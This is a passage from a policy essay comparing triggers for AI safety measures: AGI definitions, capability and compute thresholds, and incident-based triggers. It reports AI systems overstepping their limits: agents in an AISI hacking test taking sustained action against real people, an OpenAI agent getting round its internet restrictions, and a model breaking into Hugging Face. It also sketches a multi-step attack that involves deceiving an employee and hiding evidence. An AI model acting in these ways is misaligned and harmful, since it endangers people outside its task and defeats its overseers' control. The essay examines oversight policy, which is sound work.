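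These guarantees also assume that the model is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the positions the testers prepared, which the tests can't confirm. Published results can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected reports of zero or almost no successes. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, whereas Anthropic counted challenges and allowed 30 attempts at each, so the two numbers can't be used in the same formula. If a report gives a figure of 0 per cent without the number of attempts, the figure may have been rounded.

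Kaur thinks safety tests still have value. A run of 520 harmless answers is about 14 times as likely from a model that misbehaves on 0.5 per cent of prompts as from one that misbehaves on 1 per cent, but only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. For rare dangers, better methods help more than larger tests. Kaur gives the example of a method that would expose 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. If one attempt with this method finds nothing, the result is as informative as about 4,400 routine prompts.

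Precautionary triggers are a reasonable response to this imbalance. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if a model had a dangerous ability, they are worth their cost when the chance that it has the ability is more than 1 per cent. A developer who waited for proof would demand much more certainty than the decision requires. Anthropic and OpenAI followed this reasoning when they added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra because they could no longer rule out the danger.

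The disadvantage of a precautionary trigger is that developers may soon be unable to rule out any dangerous capability. Every leading model would then get the same safeguards, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them. This is tolerable if the safeguard is a filter, but banning every leading model would be very expensive. A precautionary trigger would work even worse for AGI. Some people thought GPT-4 already qualified, so a company that had to rule out AGI under every definition could not have done so in 2023.

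### Companies as their own judges

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether their models have crossed capability thresholds, much as OpenAI's board was at first the only judge of whether the company had built AGI. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 frameworks zero for internal audit. They point out that independent checks in other high-risk industries help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

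Outside reviewers can find important mistakes. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

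Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress has since produced a closer case. In August 2026 the company reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by that date.

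METR then studied the acceleration itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate as roughly twofold, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

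This resembles the confusion at OpenAI over AGI, except that better data could lead to agreement. Anthropic, METR and Cotra were all trying to decide whether roughly the same rate of progress had reached two, and the best estimate was close to two. OpenAI's executives would still have to decide which meaning of AGI to use, even with better data about Astra.

Relying on expectations can help Anthropic act in time, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its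 main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

Governments could provide stronger checks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as one where companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a developer promises only to "consider" a pause, it is hard to show that it broke that promise.

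*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies set common hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners work inside the companies. This would address the conflict of interest more directly, but the examiners would still need reliable tests and enough expertise to notice when a developer's tests were faulty.

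### Changing the rules as a model approaches

On 18 August 2026, 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the framework, mostly written in 2023, no longer suited its models. A company attracts suspicion when it rewrites the framework by which its models are being judged.

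OpenAI had a good reason to rewrite its rules, however. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Keeping the old rules would have preserved that mistake, and OpenAI made monitoring stricter while it was rewriting them.

Other changes are harder to defend. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that companies had weakened without a clear explanation. Some companies also judge the risk from their models relative to their competitors' models, which could lower standards across the industry. If each company allows itself to release a model slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous one already on sale, the accepted level of risk rises with each release. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research twice, and an outsider could reasonably wonder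 whether it did so to correct the concept or to avoid the consequences of reaching the threshold.

Companies could reduce this suspicion by publishing a log that explains each change, and by judging each model under the rules in force when testing began unless the new rules are stricter. Current practice is already better than what happened with AGI, because companies publish new versions of their frameworks and anyone can compare them, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft adopted their $100 billion test in private.

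### What a list of abilities leaves out

A model can become much more dangerous without improving dramatically at any one ability. An attack might require finding a target, writing software, deceiving an employee and hiding the evidence. If a model succeeds at each step 30 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack 0.8 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). If each rate rises to 80 per cent, it completes the attack 41 per cent of the time, about 50 times as often. Yet it would still be below a threshold of 90 per cent for each ability. Testers can catch this by testing the whole attack, but only if someone has thought of that combination.

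Loss of control is hard to put on a list of capabilities because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In August 2026, agents in a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had been given internet access so that they would have an attacker's usual tools. The testers could have learned from a high hacking score that the agents could do harm, but not that they would pursue people outside the test. Some frameworks do include thresholds for loss of control, but Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' planned safeguards against it were mostly open research questions.

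The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have no threshold for putting large numbers of people out of work. A model could do most office jobs without helping anyone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues treat effects on jobs as a systemic risk, one that arises from widespread use rather than a particular attack or malfunction. It may be sensible to leave unemployment out of a company's safety framework, since filters can't prevent it and governments can respond with taxes, benefits and retraining. But some government then has to watch for job losses, because tests for hacking won't show that they are coming.

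Bengio and colleagues describe another danger that comes from widespread use. If hospitals, banks and schools all depend on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them at once. Testing how good a model is at biology would not reveal this danger. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of, and most of the 12 companies scored close to zero for committing to look for them.

This is the best argument for keeping some concept of generality. Broad ability allows a model to combine skills, replace many kinds of worker and cause harm in areas nobody was checking. But the argument doesn't require an AGI threshold. In the example of the four-step attack, the danger grows throughout, and faster as the model improves at its weakest steps, with no jump when it becomes as good as the average person at each step.

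### Can a research or autonomy threshold stand in for generality?

Companies might reply that their thresholds for automated research already address this. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, many abilities may soon improve, including some that nobody has listed. Reaching a research threshold can therefore be a sign that the rest of the list will soon be out of date. AI may also reach this threshold long before it can do every job.

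The reply is stronger than it looks, because part of the evidence for faster research is progress in general ability. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has roughly doubled since October 2025. Researchers can therefore use a concept of generality, through this index, to measure how fast AI is improving without saying when it becomes AGI.

But a model's effect on research is a poor guide to how well it can do some other kinds of work. METR's latest results suggest that models are better at tasks whose answers a computer can check than at tasks requiring judgement. A company might speed up research mainly by automating programming, and learn little about whether its models could collect taxes or manage staff. A model might also replace many clerks and translators but barely change AI research, in which case the threshold would give no warning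 of the job losses.

Thresholds on autonomy, meaning how long or how independently a system can work, address the risk of losing control more directly. A model that can't work alone for more than a few minutes will struggle to carry out a long plan. However, METR's time horizon is measured mostly on software tasks, and several agents could divide a plan between them even if none could complete it alone. These thresholds solve part of the problem, but someone still has to monitor how broad AI's abilities are and how many people rely on it.

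### Triggers based on incidents

An incident-based trigger applies when something has gone wrong, so nobody has to predict the problem or list it in advance. After the incident in August, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. By 1 October it could resume most of the work. OpenAI paused training in September for a similar reason, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Neither organisation had to decide whether the system was AGI or had crossed a capability threshold before acting.

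An incident that triggers a rule may be the disaster that the rule was supposed to prevent. A trigger works much better if it includes near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage. Even then, people have to notice the incident and report it, and the company responsible may have reasons not to. Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work.

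Counting incidents is less useful than responding to serious ones. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars. A company whose cars need fewer human interventions may have better software, or it may drive them only on quiet roads. Likewise, an AI developer with excellent monitoring could report more incidents than a careless one. Punishing high counts would give companies a reason to stop looking for incidents, while requiring them to investigate each serious one would not.

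### Four kinds of trigger compared

The ratings below are for a trigger meant to prevent serious harm, as people could realistically operate it in late 2026.

| | AGI line | Capability thresholds | Computing thresholds | Incident-based triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Fit to the harm | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Timeliness | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |
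| Coverage | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Independence of the judge | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Ease of revision | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |

Computing thresholds are the easiest to measure because a developer can count training operations. Capability tests can show that a model has an ability but can seldom show that it lacks one. A serious incident is usually clear once someone finds it, but some will go unnoticed. An AGI threshold is hard to measure because the same model still qualifies under some definitions and not others.

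Capability thresholds fit the harm well when the threat model behind them is right. Incident-based triggers also fit it well, because an incident is either the harm itself or something closely related. Training compute and comparisons with human workers don't indicate which harm to expect. Compute thresholds make up for this by applying before training is complete, and capability thresholds can apply before release, provided that the tests keep up with the models. An AGI threshold might be reached years after a narrower system had become dangerous, and incident-based triggers are designed to apply only after an incident.

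Every option gets the same rating for coverage, but they miss different things. An AGI line would include a broadly capable system that no list had anticipated, but not a narrow one that was excellent at hacking. Capability thresholds would cover the hacking system but miss dangers that nobody had listed. Computing thresholds cover large models of every kind but miss small ones. They also miss improvements from using more computing power to answer each question, which Bengio and colleagues say may undermine thresholds on training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against relying on training compute alone, for reasons like these. Incident-based triggers can reveal dangers that nobody anticipated, but only after an incident has happened.

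Developers still control most of the evidence about capabilities, and under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, only OpenAI could have started the process for declaring AGI. But outsiders can estimate computing power from the size of a data centre, and victims of an attack, such as Hugging Face, can report it. The California report points out that developers may not know what happens after release, especially with models that anyone can download, so others may have to look for harm.

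Companies can quickly revise their capability thresholds and their responses to incidents, which lets them correct mistakes but also avoid consequences. The European Commission can change its computing threshold without new legislation, but California's legislature has to amend the law to change the state's threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their AGI threshold between themselves, but if governments wrote one into a treaty, they would all have to agree on any new definition.
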